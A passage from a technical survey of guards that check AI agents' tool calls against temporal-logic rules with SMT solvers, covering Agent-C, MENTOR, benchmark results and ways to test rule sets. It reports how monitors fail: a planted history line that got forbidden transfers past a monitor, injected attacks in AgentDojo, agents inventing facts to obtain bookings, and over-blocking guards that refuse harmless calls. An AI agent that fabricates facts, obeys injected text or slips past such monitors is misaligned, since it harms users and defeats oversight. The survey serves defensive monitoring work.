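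The backward search stops if the lookups are acyclic, meaning that no chain of lookups leads back to the type it started from. For example, invoices lead to vendors and vendors to countries, so each invoice variable `i` gives only three terms: `i`, `vendor(i)` and `country(vendor(i))`. The function `manager` is cyclic because it leads from one employee to another. If the agent passes a request up the hierarchy until it reaches the director, the search produces `manager(a) = director`, then `manager(manager(a)) = director`, and so on without end.

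Local finiteness allows some cycles, because it requires only that the number of terms with different meanings be finite. For example, suppose every account has a main account, and a main account is its own main account. Then `main(main(a))` always equals `main(a)`, and the search for transfers to account X finds nothing new after one round.

Rules can combine acyclic lookups with numbers if they only compare the numbers and no lookup takes a number as its input. The concert-ticket rule, under which an agent must always hold the cheapest offer, meets these conditions. It doesn't have bounded lookback, because it may compare the prices of any number of tickets. A rule that looks up `discount_for(total)` doesn't meet the conditions, because the lookup takes a number as its input.

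The assumption that known rows never change fails if a vendor may correct an invoice. In that case, `total(i)` can't be a lookup, and the log has to store the total in a variable that can change. Gianola and colleagues leave databases with changing entries for later work.

### Rules that need only one satisfiability test

Violations of safety rules are always permanent, so a monitor only has to test whether a currently satisfied rule can still be broken. This makes verdicts computable for some rules that add numbers at every step.

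A spending limit is a typical example:

```
Xw G ( paid = prev(paid) + amount )  ∧  G ( paid ≤ 20400 )
```

The spending limit has unbounded lookback, like the running total above, but a continuation breaks it with just one wrong sum or one total above the limit. Geatti and colleagues prove that satisfiability is decidable for formulas whose only temporal operators are F ("eventually"), X ("next") and Xw ("weak next"), whatever arithmetic they contain, as long as the theory is decidable. Each condition in such a formula has to hold only once, so a trace has to meet only a limited number of conditions. The negation of the spending limit has this form.

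Winkler and colleagues use such results to prove that their monitor, which rewrites the rule after each call, stops on a wider class of safety rules. They also prove a counterpart for rules that stay satisfied once they are satisfied. In that case, only the conditions that may have to hold repeatedly must be comparisons, and addition is allowed in a condition that has to hold once. With U ("until"), which requires its left side to hold at every position before its right side does, an agent collecting quotes could follow this rule:

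```
X ( ( price ≤ prev(price) )  U  ( price + fee ≤ 10000 ) )
```

Each quote must be no higher than the one before it until a quote plus the delivery fee is at most 100 dollars. The condition checked repeatedly is a plain comparison between quotes, and the sum has to be within the limit only once.

The original invoice and directory rules are also safety rules, but they don't fit the backward algorithm as written. They quantify over any number of invoices and directories, while the algorithm has a fixed list of variables. This is why the computation graph above needed a single invoice per session. The mismatch doesn't affect the verdict, because the recorded calls already determine it.

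### Paths and other strings

An early verdict about paths matters when a rule also requires the agent to write a particular file. If the log ends every normalised path with exactly one slash, path containment becomes a plain prefix test, because `/srv/reports-old/` doesn't begin with `/srv/reports/`. Suppose the user may narrow the confirmed directory but never widen it, and the agent must eventually write the July report:

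```
Xw G ( prefix(prev(dir), dir) )
∧ G ( write → prefix(dir, path) )
∧ F ( write ∧ path = "/srv/reports/july.csv/" )
```

Here `prefix(d, p)` means that p begins with d. The search works backwards from the required write. The current directory must contain some next directory, which must contain the report file. This is possible exactly when the current directory contains the report file. Another step backwards gives the same condition, so the search stops. If the user narrows the confirmation to `/srv/reports/archive/`, the monitor can signal at once that the agent will never be able to write the file.

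In 2016, Stéphane Demri and Morgan Deters proved that satisfiability is decidable with polynomial memory for linear temporal logic whose atoms compare strings by prefix, including strings at different positions. Their proof describes the strings by the lengths of their longest common prefixes, which turns the problem into one about whole numbers. The link is closest for strings made of a single letter, where one string is a prefix of another exactly when it is no longer than the other. Strings also have gaps, as whole numbers do. For example, no directory lies strictly between `/srv/` and `/srv/reports/`.

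The result is for infinite traces, but it extends to finite ones if a proposition marks the last call. A monitor could then test the remaining rule and its negation after each call. For this, the procedure would also have to accept fixed strings, because the recorded paths are fixed strings.

Rules that compare endings as well as beginnings are harder because the prefix order and the suffix order then restrict the same strings. Dominik Peteler and Karin Quaas showed in 2022 that an algorithm can decide whether an automaton has an accepting run if its transitions compare the string at one position with the string at the next by prefix and suffix. Their automata have only one string at each position, but the July report rule needs two, `dir` and `path`, so their result wouldn't cover it if we added suffix comparisons across steps. Checking for a fixed ending such as ".csv" is easier because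 it involves only one position.

Concatenation across steps makes the problem undecidable again. Suppose an agent names each backup by adding ".bak" to the previous name:

```
name = prev(name) + ".bak"
```

The number of ".bak" suffixes on the name works as a counter. Adding ".bak" increases it by one, the condition `prev(name) = name + ".bak"` decreases it by one, and comparing the name with the original tests for zero. Two such names can simulate a two-counter machine, so no algorithm can always give the right verdict. A prefix test, which we can write as `path = dir + z`, doesn't cause this problem because z can be any string, whereas the backup rule fixes exactly what the agent adds at each step.

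### What the prototypes cost

Felli and colleagues built their prototype in Python, using Z3 and cvc5 for the arithmetic. The prototype first checks whether a rule belongs to one of the decidable classes, then builds and displays the monitor. They report no formula sizes or running times.

Gianola and colleagues tested their prototype, MONTHE, which uses cvc5, on 21 rules with five traces each. The table gives the combined times for all five traces, probably in seconds, though the paper doesn't state the unit. The total includes work outside the two phases listed.

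| Rule | Formula size | Total | Building the automaton | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop, a short property | 8 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Concert tickets | 48 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Concert tickets, ending with a given ticket | 53 | 2.88 | 1.46 | 0.52 |
| Book writing, part of the process | 75 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| Web shop, structure | 85 | 6.82 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Lasertec, dynamics | 101 | 158.08 | 144.69 | 1.26 |
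| Web shop, dynamics | 143 | 121.04 | 104.06 | 1.83 |

The two slowest rules describe how an entire process may change its data from one step to the next. MONTHE spent 92% and 86% of its running time on these rules building their automata. Formula size is only a rough guide to running time, since the rule of size 101 took longer than the one of size 143. A deployer can build the automaton and its conditions before any session starts and store them for later sessions, so monitoring time matters more while an agent is waiting. We can't convert monitoring time into a time per call because the paper gives no trace lengths, only that they varied.

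The September 2026 comparison by Winkler and colleagues also found that preparation takes most of the time. In a C++ version of the method, which is faster than the Python prototype they also tested, building the automaton and its conditions took more than 99% of the running time. Their own monitor, which does no preparation, needed on average 28% of the C++ version's time on the problems that both solved, and 12% of the Python prototype's. It was faster on every one of these problems. But these figures count all the preparation time against a single trace, and an agent that runs thousands of sessions under the same rules would spread that time across all of them.

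For rules without arithmetic, preparation is more worthwhile when it succeeds. Winkler and colleagues extracted rules from logs of real business processes and checked them on 3,637 pairs of a rule set and a trace, with a limit of three minutes for each pair:

| Method | Pairs finished | Median time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, built with the Spot library | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Rewriting the rule after each call | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
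| Rewriting until the automaton is ready | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

The combined method starts checking immediately while a second thread builds the automaton, and switches to the automaton if that thread finishes. It should also suit rules whose arithmetic stays within single calls, because once a solver has worked out which atoms can be true at the same time, those rules need only an automaton. Winkler and colleagues did not build a combined version for arithmetic that spans several calls.

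## Using a solver while the agent writes a tool call

A deployer who can't prepare every verdict in advance can use a solver to get one each time the agent proposes a call. Agent-C (Kamath et al.) puts the whole trace and all the rules into a Z3 query for every call. MENTOR (Anand et al.) prepares the order of calls before the session and uses Z3 only for arguments.

### Rules in Agent-C

Agent-C has three temporal constraints, each of which relates calls to two tools, P and Q:

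| Constraint | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `before(P, φ, Q, ψ)` | Every call to P that satisfies φ has an earlier call to Q that satisfies ψ | The agent opens a file before reading it |
| `after(P, φ, Q, ψ)` | Every call to P that satisfies φ has a later call to Q that satisfies ψ | The agent closes every file it opens |
| `sequence(P, φ, Q, ψ)` | Some call to P satisfies φ and a later call to Q satisfies ψ | The agent uses a resource and later disposes of it |

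A trace with no call to P satisfies `before` and `after` but not `sequence`. An author can negate `sequence` to forbid two calls in a given order, and use `forall` and `exists` for conditions on single calls.

The conditions can compare values, add and multiply numbers, join strings, measure their length and test for a substring. In a `before` constraint, ψ can also use the earlier call's output and the tool's state just before P runs. An `after` constraint can use only arguments, because nobody knows what a future call will return.

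The language has no subtraction, so the invoice rule becomes a + d = t. It is harder to get t and d into one condition, because `before` compares a payment with only one earlier call, while the total and the discount come from two. Tool outputs are also strings, and the language lists no function that turns them into numbers. The developer of the invoice tool can solve both problems by supplying two functions that read its state, here called `invoice_total` and `approved_discount`:

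```
before( pay(id = i, amount = a), True,
        read_invoice(id = j),
        i == j && a + state(approved_discount(i)) == state(invoice_total(i)) )
&&
before( pay(id = i, amount = a), True,
        request_discount(id = k),
        i == k )
```

These functions return current values, so the rule uses a corrected total even if the agent hasn't reread the invoice. But a developer who writes these functions could as easily write one that returns the amount due.

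The directory rule needs only one earlier call. Agent-C has no prefix test, but on normalised paths its substring test can do the same job:

```
before( write(path = p), True,
        c:confirm_directory(path = d),
        output(c) == "yes" && contains(concat("/", p, "/"), concat("/", d, "/")) )
```

The added slash creates a double slash at the start of each path. Normalised paths have no other double slash, so a match can only begin at the start. The string `//srv/reports-old/july.csv/` doesn't contain `//srv/reports/`. The root directory needs separate handling, as it did with the corrected string test.

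### One formula for the rules and the trace

Suppose the agent has read INV-7 and obtained the discount, and now proposes to pay 20,400 cents. Agent-C gives Z3 a formula with this content:

```
  call 0 = read_invoice("INV-7"), output "24000"
∧ call 1 = request_discount("INV-7"), output "3600"
∧ call 2 = pay("INV-7", 20400), with total 24000 and discount 3600 in the tool's state
∧ every rule holds over the whole trace
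∧ the trace ends at some position and stays ended
```

The formula does not fix the calls from position 3 onward, so Z3 can search for calls that make it true. If it finds them, a compliant continuation exists. Here the trace can end at position 3, because 20,400 + 3,600 = 24,000 and no duty remains, so Z3 returns "satisfiable" and the tool runs.

If the agent proposes 24,000 instead, the rule requires 24,000 + 3,600 to equal 24,000. Later calls can't change that, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and Agent-C discards the call.

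Kamath and colleagues describe Agent-C as checking calls during generation, but their algorithm sends nothing to Z3 until the arguments are complete:

1. The model writes a tool name. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C asks Z3 whether the session may end here.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. Agent-C checks each one's type and has the model rewrite any that fail.
3. Once the call has all its required arguments, Agent-C reads the tool's state and sends the query to Z3.
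4. If Z3 returns "satisfiable", the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C goes back to the tool name and the model tries again.
5. When the attempts run out, Agent-C records an error message, which the model sees before its next call.

Going back to the tool name requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models usually don't provide. For those models, Agent-C sends the entire prompt again. On Qwen3-8B, which allows both methods, going back discarded an average of 18 tokens each time the retail agent ran the model, compared with 257 when Agent-C resent the prompt. The agent also completed more retail tasks when Agent-C went back (42.1%) than when it resent the prompt (36.5%).

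### "Unknown" and the two-minute limit

Agent-C's language allows products of unknown integers, so no algorithm can answer every query the language can express. The invoice rule doesn't cause this problem, because a `before` constraint uses values that the trace already contains. Products of unknowns arise when a rule requires a later call, because Z3 has to find that call's arguments.

A rule about later calls can defeat the solver without any arithmetic. Suppose an author writes that every status report must be followed by another:

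```
after( report(), True, report(), True )
```

This rule requires another report after each one. Every session ends, so the last report always breaks the rule, and the agent should never send any reports. SMT solvers mostly handle a rule about "every call" by applying it to particular calls. Each application adds one more report, which is still possible if the session ends later, so this method never reaches a contradiction. Z3 would probably return "unknown" or reach the two-minute limit that Kamath and colleagues set.

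Agent-C treats both outcomes like "unsatisfiable" and discards the call. This prevents violations, because a call runs only after Z3 has found a compliant continuation. Discarding the call is right in the status-report example, but Agent-C also discards a harmless call if Z3 fails to find a compliant continuation that exists. Every query contains all the rules, so one difficult duty can block unrelated calls, such as looking up an order, until the agent fulfils it. Each new attempt can take another two minutes. The error message lists only possible reasons, so the agent may not learn whether the call broke a rule or Z3 didn't reach an answer.

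Kamath and colleagues don't report how often Z3 failed to answer. A deployer could make these failures less disruptive by evaluating the `before` constraints directly whenever Z3 returns "unknown". If the constraints hold, the proposed payment is correct according to the recorded values, and the remaining risk is that the agent can't fulfil a later duty. That risk may be acceptable for a lookup but not for an irreversible transfer.

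If the model stops while an `after` constraint is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error instead of sending the agent back to finish.

### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The benchmark has no tool that records the user's approval, so they added one. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the customer and ran the tests three times. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. "Success" in the table counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a policy.

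| Agent | Guard | Retail: compliant | Retail: success | Airline: compliant | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
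| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Across both domains, success rates rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues. Agent-C's strictness may have caused Qwen3-32B to fail some airline tasks, since the model completed slightly more of them with AgentSpec, at much lower compliance. The results don't show whether these failures involved forbidden calls or calls that Z3 couldn't decide.

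The difference was larger when the simulated customer wanted something the policy forbids. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard followed the policy 23.5% of the time and completed the harmful request 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, these figures were 100% and 0%.

Perfect compliance depends on the encoded rules being right. The substring test for refunds accepts more than another customer's gift card:

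| Refund goes to | Contains `gift_card` | Policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own gift card | yes | yes |
| Another customer's gift card | yes | no |
| A gift card number that doesn't exist | yes | no |
| A PayPal account not used for the order | no | no |

The rule has to check the customer's account, because no string test on the identifier can show who owns the card. Agent-C already had a state function for this, `payment_method_works`, which returns true only if the customer has the payment method and can use it. But the instructions for writing rules limited it to exchanges and changes to pending orders. None of the 17 retail attacks sends a delivered order's refund to a gift card that the customer doesn't own, so the tests couldn't reveal the gap.

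Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per benign task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 with no guard. Kamath and colleagues did not measure the solver's time separately. AgentSpec uses no solver and still added 76 seconds, probably in part because a guarded agent has to retry calls and complete steps that an unguarded one skips. The 71 seconds that Agent-C added beyond that include constrained generation and discarded tokens as well as Z3. Smaller models slowed down proportionally more. Qwen3-8B, for example, took 331 seconds per retail task instead of 149.

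### A game graph for order and a solver for arguments

MENTOR separates the two parts of a rule. Before any session, it turns the temporal requirements into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which determines their results. The environment is a player because the agent can't control whether a manager approves a discount or a payment goes through. Whenever the agent has to act, MENTOR marks a tool as unsafe if calling it would make a violation unavoidable, and as progressing if calling it would bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty.

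Suppose the agent must read an invoice, then get a discount approved, then pay successfully once. The call `done` ends the session. The marks would be:

| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | `request_discount`, `pay`, `done` | `read_invoice` |
| Invoice read | `pay`, `done` | `request_discount` |
| Discount approved | `done` | `pay` |
| Payment confirmed | `pay` | `done` |

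During the session, MENTOR only has to look up the current situation. If the agent tries to pay right after reading the invoice, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests `request_discount`. It also rejects `done` while a duty remains open, up to a limit. In one set of tests the limit was 25 tool calls, so an agent could still finish with the invoice unpaid.

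The graph ignores amounts, which MENTOR leaves to separate constraints on each call's arguments. These can refer to the latest earlier event of a given kind, so the invoice rule is short:

```
amount == last(read(i)).total − last(approved(i)).discount
```

MENTOR ignores letter case when it matches invoice numbers, so `INV-7` and `inv-7` count as the same invoice. Its prefix test also ignores case, which is unsafe for the directory rule on Linux.

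The values in these constraints may come from a language model. When a tool returns free text, a model called the labeler converts it to a fixed label, and the solver assumes the label is correct. In one group of tasks, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but on at most 7% with any of five open models that had no special training. With a 4-billion-parameter labeler trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the rate was 68%.

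### Repairing a wrong argument

If the agent proposes to pay 24,000 cents, MENTOR fills in the recorded total and discount and has Z3 solve for the amount. Z3 returns 20,400, and MENTOR suggests the same call with that amount.

The invoice number has to stay fixed during this search. Otherwise the solver could satisfy the rule by choosing a different invoice on which 24,000 is due. Anand and colleagues fix the route of a flight booking in the same way and let Z3 change the travel class.

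If several values are permitted, the solver can return any of them. The published condition for flights excludes only business class when the traveller has no urgent reason, so first class would also satisfy it. MENTOR suggested economy in the tests, so its full constraints are probably stricter. For numbers, *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) also requires the new value to be the permitted value closest to the rejected one. This is a bad choice for payments with a tolerance. If the rule accepts 20,398 to 20,402 and the agent proposed 24,000, the closest permitted amount is 20,402, the most expensive one. A rule's author should ask for the value closest to t − d instead.

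The number type also matters. Anand and colleagues describe the constraints in their main text as linear integer arithmetic with strings, but their appendix represents numeric arguments as real variables and allows multiplication and division. The invoice rule gives 20,400 with either type, but for the invoice of 10,001 cents in two equal instalments, MENTOR could suggest paying 5,000.5 cents if it uses reals, which the payment tool can't accept. However, constraints that multiply unknowns remain decidable over the reals.

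A repaired call can also keep the agent from inventing facts. In the flight tests, the tool's refusal message included the rule that business class requires an urgent reason, and unguarded agents often made one up. MENTOR suggests an economy booking before the agent sees that message.

### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran most of their tests on *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of 191 tasks in four domains from the same group, and ran each task five times. Besides AgentSpec and DynaGuard, they included Progent, in which a language model writes rules and updates them during the session. They did not compare their system directly with Agent-C because they believed its code was not yet public, although Kamath and colleagues link to a repository.

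MENTOR can deliver its advice as text or by changing the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. The table gives the share of single runs that succeeded with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Domain | None | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, text | MENTOR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 71% | 66% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (a clinic) | 48% | 54% | 45% | 47% | 78% | 68% |
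| Retail | 31% | 47% | 33% | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Airline | 46% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 75% | 70% |

Much of the gain seems to come from the suggested calls. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and 5 runs ended without a flight. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row. In Operations, however, the larger Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often with AgentSpec (84% of runs) than with MENTOR (79%).

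The proprietary models also improved. The share of retail tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On banking tasks from AgentOrca, a benchmark by a different group, Qwen3-8B went from 37% to 80% on the same measure.

Anand and colleagues excluded SOP-Bench, a third benchmark, from their main results because its scoring doesn't check tool arguments. Its patient-registration tool returns the stored correct answer whatever the agent enters. In 68% of the unguarded Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, the agent had entered statuses that contradicted its own lookups.

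As with Agent-C, there is no separate figure for solver time. Qwen3-8B took 16.0 seconds per proposed retail call without a guard, 13.0 with MENTOR's text advice and 14.8 with changed token probabilities. Anand and colleagues call the overhead negligible, but the number of calls per task rose from 3.7 without a guard to 6.2 with text advice and 12.4 with changed probabilities. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 59, 81 and 183 seconds per task. Some of the extra calls are steps the unguarded agent should have taken. Gemma 4 writes much faster, so its times give a better idea of how long the checking takes. Its Operations calls took 0.64 seconds without a guard and 0.75 with text advice, and Z3 can account for only part of that small difference.

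All the models in both evaluations are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Newer models may break fewer rules on ordinary tasks and so benefit less from a guard. A guard would still be necessary, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93.0% of ordinary tasks but only 23.5% of those with a malicious customer.

### When a solver is worth its cost

A solver is useful when a rule depends on a value that nobody has supplied yet.

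| Situation | What is unknown | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete call, rule about earlier calls | Nothing | Direct evaluation |
| Wrong amount, one equation | The amount | Subtraction |
| Wrong arguments that constrain one another | Several arguments | Solver |
| Partly written call | The rest of the call | Solver, or precomputed ranges |
| Duty to make a later call | The later call's arguments | Precomputed condition, or solver with a time limit |

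For complete calls and rules about the past, ContrAgent's checks took a median of less than a millisecond. Tiffany and colleagues also avoid using a solver. They match the history and the proposed call against regular expressions that can store values. Z3 would give the same verdicts on such calls, but it could also return "unknown".

The monitor must check whether the agent can still complete a partly written call correctly. *ChopChop* (2025) calls text completable if some continuation satisfies the constraint, and constrained generation allows only tokens that keep the text completable. If the agent has written `amount = 24`, the finished amount must be 24 or lie between 240 and 249, 2,400 and 2,499, 24,000 and 24,999, and so on. None of these ranges contains the required amount, 20,400, so the monitor can forbid the digit 4 after the 2. Each range is a pair of linear inequalities, so the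 solver query needs no conversion between strings and numbers.

A solver becomes more useful if the payment call also has a discount argument that the agent writes after the amount. If the two must add up to 24,000 and the discount can be from 0 to 3,600, the amount must be between 20,400 and 24,000, so its first digit must be 2. MENTOR constrains each argument separately while the model writes, so it could allow an amount of 21,000 and then a discount of 3,600, which add up to 24,600. It therefore checks the finished call again. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) describes a system that queries an SMT solver before every token when a model generates network data. This catches invalid combinations earlier, but even a five-digit amount can take several queries instead of one.

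Duties can justify a solver even when the proposed call is complete. Suppose the agent accepts an invoice with a tool that takes the total as an argument, and must later pay it within the limits from the first section:

```
after( accept_invoice(id = i, total = t), True,
       pay(id = j, amount = a, discount = d), i == j && a + d == t )
&&
forall( pay(amount = a, discount = d), a <= 20000 && d <= 3600 )
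```

If the agent proposes to accept INV-7 with a total of 24,000, direct evaluation finds nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't paid anything yet. No permitted payment and discount add up to more than 23,600, so Agent-C's query is unsatisfiable and Agent-C refuses the call before the duty arises. MENTOR's graph ignores amounts, so it would allow the call, and the problem would appear only when the agent tried to pay and Z3 found no repair.

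Even here, the solver doesn't have to run during the session, because quantifier elimination turns the two constraints into the condition t ≤ 23,600. A monitor can check this condition with a single comparison each time the agent accepts an invoice.

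## Testing a set of rules before it is used

Monitors and solvers apply a rule as written, including any mistakes, and the writer may be a language model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a 26-billion-parameter model to turn the written policies of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, into rules that allow or block tool calls. Twenty-nine of the 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 7 of the 53 for the retail policy named real tools but had structural faults.

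A deployer can look for such faults before any agent runs. Checking the argument bindings first makes sense, because later tests are meaningless if an atom reads the wrong value. The deployer can then check boundary cases and look for rules that contradict each other or can never fire.

### Argument bindings

A binding connects a variable in a rule to an argument or result of a tool. In NOMOS, the model picks each condition from a fixed list, which also names the arguments that the condition reads. An ordinary program then checks the bindings by comparing those names with the parameters that the tool declares. It found 8 airline candidates and 1 retail candidate whose condition read an argument that the guarded tool doesn't accept. Five of those airline candidates applied an insurance clause to the tool that changes flights. A frontier model made the same kind of mistake in 6 of 91 candidates,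 so the check is still needed with a stronger model.

The effect of this mistake depends on the rule's form. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. If the argument doesn't exist, the condition never holds, so the rule blocks every call. A prohibition blocks a call only while its condition holds, so the same mistake makes it block none. Suppose the payment tool calls its argument `amount_cents`, the rule reads `amount`, and any comparison with a missing value is false:

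```
block pay unless amount = total − discount      refuses every payment
block pay if amount ≠ total − discount          refuses no payment
```

The invoice rule accepts a payment with no amount, so it would fail in the same way as the prohibition. Users soon notice a rule that blocks every payment, but they may not notice one that blocks nothing until the agent pays a wrong amount.

Yu and colleagues saw a prohibition fail this way in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where injected attacks succeeded through an executed call in 15 of 105 runs. They replaced its condition with a broader one that checks an argument the tool does have and refuses any target the user didn't name. No attack succeeded with the new condition, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

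They also found that without any checks on the candidate rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. When they turned off only the argument check, 3 of 10 airline rules were broken.

For computed rules, the argument check needs to be stricter. NOMOS accepts a binding if the tool has at least one of the arguments that the condition reads. The equation a = t − d needs all its values, so a tool with an invoice number but no amount should fail. The check also compares only names, so the author still has to confirm types, units and sources:

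| Variable | Source | What to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice i | `id` in all three invoice tools | The tools write invoice numbers the same way |
| Amount a | `amount` in `pay` | It is an integer in the same unit as the total |
| Total t | Result of `read_invoice` | No other tool can supply it |
| Discount d | Result of `request_discount` | It comes from the manager's answer, not from the agent |
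| Path p | Every path argument of every tool that writes | No tool or argument is missing |
| Directory d | `path` in `confirm_directory` | It counts only if the result is "yes" |

If the directory binding ignores the result, a user's refusal counts as a confirmation.

### Boundary cases

A test with typical values rarely reveals a wrong comparison. If an author has two versions of a condition, a solver can find a value on which they disagree. The AWS refund policy described earlier was meant to allow "$500 or less" but tests whether the amount is below 500:

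```
(declare-const amount Int)
(assert (<= amount 500))
(assert (not (< amount 500)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat" with amount = 500, the only solution.

With only one version of a rule, the author can ask for two neighbouring values that get different verdicts. Let ok(a) mean that the rule accepts a payment of a cents. If the correct payment is 20,400 cents and the rule has a two-cent tolerance, ok(a) ∧ ¬ok(a + 1) gives 20,402, the highest permitted amount. ¬ok(a) ∧ ok(a + 1) gives 20,397, one cent below the lowest permitted amount.

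A rule with several conditions needs a test for each of them, in which that condition fails and all the others hold. The corrected invoice rule requires 0 ≤ d, d < t and a = t − d. For a total of 24,000, the solver can return these values:

| Condition that fails | Discount | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ d | −1 | 24,001 |
| d < t | 24,000 | 0 |
| a = t − d | 3,600 | 20,401 |

A solver may return any value that fits, so the author should add limits such as d ≥ −1 to keep the tests close to the boundary. If no such test exists, the condition is redundant. For example, a ≤ t would be redundant in this rule because it follows from 0 ≤ d and a = t − d.

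Somebody who has read the policy has to decide the expected verdict for each test. If a program derives the verdict from the rule's formula, the tests can reveal faults in the monitor but not in the rule.

The table below is a possible test set for the invoice rule. In each case, the agent has read INV-7 with a total of 24,000 cents and the manager has approved a discount of 3,600, unless the first column lists a different condition.

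| Change to the history | Proposed payment | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,400 | Allow |
| None | 20,399 or 20,401 | Refuse |
| None | No amount, or the text "20400" | Refuse |
| None | 20,400 in another currency | Refuse |
| None | 20,400 on INV-8 | Refuse |
| Discount of 0 | 24,000 | Allow |
| Discount of −1 | 24,001 | Refuse |
| Discount of 24,000 | 0 | Refuse |
| The agent rereads the invoice and finds a total of 21,000 | 20,400 or 17,400 | Refuse until the manager approves a new discount |
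| The agent has seen the total only in an e-mail | 20,400 | Refuse |

The test set includes the e-mail test because Kekatos and colleagues got forbidden transfers past a monitor by planting a single line in the history. If the rule calculates a percentage discount, the test set also needs an invoice whose discount ends in exactly half a cent.

Strings have no next value, so a test can use a path one character longer instead. The path `/srv/reports` has 12 characters, so adding `(assert (= (str.len p) 13))` to the earlier query for the prefix flaw makes the solver return a sibling directory such as `/srv/reports2`.

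The directory rule's test set assumes that `/srv/reports` is both the confirmed directory and the working directory:

| Proposed path | Expected | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/reports/july.csv` | Allow | Ordinary case |
| `/srv/reports/1.0..2.0` | Allow | Two dots inside a name |
| `/srv/reports2` | Refuse | Sibling directory |
| `/srv/report` | Refuse | One character short |
| `/srv` | Refuse | Parent directory |
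| `/srv/reports/../payroll/july.csv` | Refuse | ".." |
| `/srv/reports/archive/july.csv`, where `archive` links to `/srv/payroll` | Refuse | Symbolic link |
| Empty string | Refuse | Missing path |
| `/srv/reports/july.csv`, after the user answered "no" | Refuse | Result of the confirmation |
| `/srv/payroll/july.csv`, after the user confirmed an empty string | Refuse | Missing directory |

The rule needs a separate guard against empty strings. An empty path resolves to the working directory, which the rule accepts here. An empty string as the confirmed directory is more dangerous, because the corrected string test then checks only whether a path begins with a slash, so it accepts every absolute path. The link test needs a real test directory, since a solver that handles only strings can't create a link.

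### Contradictions between rules

Suppose the finance department adds a rule that no payment may exceed 10,000 cents. The agent has an invoice for 24,000 cents, and a manager can approve a discount of at most 3,600. Naming the conditions allows the solver to list the ones that clash:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const d Int)
(assert (! (= a (- 24000 d)) :named invoice_rule))
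(assert (! (<= a 10000)      :named payment_cap))
(assert (! (<= 0 d 3600)     :named discount_cap))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The solver returns "unsat" and lists all three names. The invoice rule requires a payment of at least 20,400 cents, but the payment cap allows only 10,000. Removing any one condition makes the query satisfiable. Without the discount cap, for example, a discount of 14,000 cents would satisfy the other two conditions.

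If the total is also unknown, eliminating a and d leaves the condition t ≤ 13,600, so the rules block payment of every larger invoice. The solver can't determine whether that is intended, perhaps because staff pay large invoices themselves, or whether somebody entered a cap in dollars as cents.

A plain consistency test of the rule set would miss this conflict. Both rules only restrict payments, so a session without payments satisfies them. To find the conflict, the author has to test whether the rules allow a session that includes a payment on this invoice, and should run a similar test for every tool the agent needs.

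Xiao and colleagues test whether the contracts in their library can all apply and hold at the same time. They treat each comparison as a plain proposition and add the arithmetic relations between them, such as the fact that a count of at most 5 excludes a count above 7. If the test fails, they list every minimal group of conflicting contracts, except those whose contracts can never apply at the same time. A list of excluded pairs would not be enough for the invoice example, because any two of its three conditions are compatible.

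Rules about order can also block each other. In NOMOS, the retail clause that requires authenticating users before other actions became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. The program exempts the tools needed to satisfy a rule, but it examines one rule at a time. Suppose one rule requires an approved discount before `read_invoice`, and another requires a call to `read_invoice` before `request_discount`. Each rule passes on its own, but the agent can never make either call. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with such a deadlock, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem. Requiring the session to include a call to `read_invoice` would expose the deadlock.

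### Checking the rules against a model of the tools

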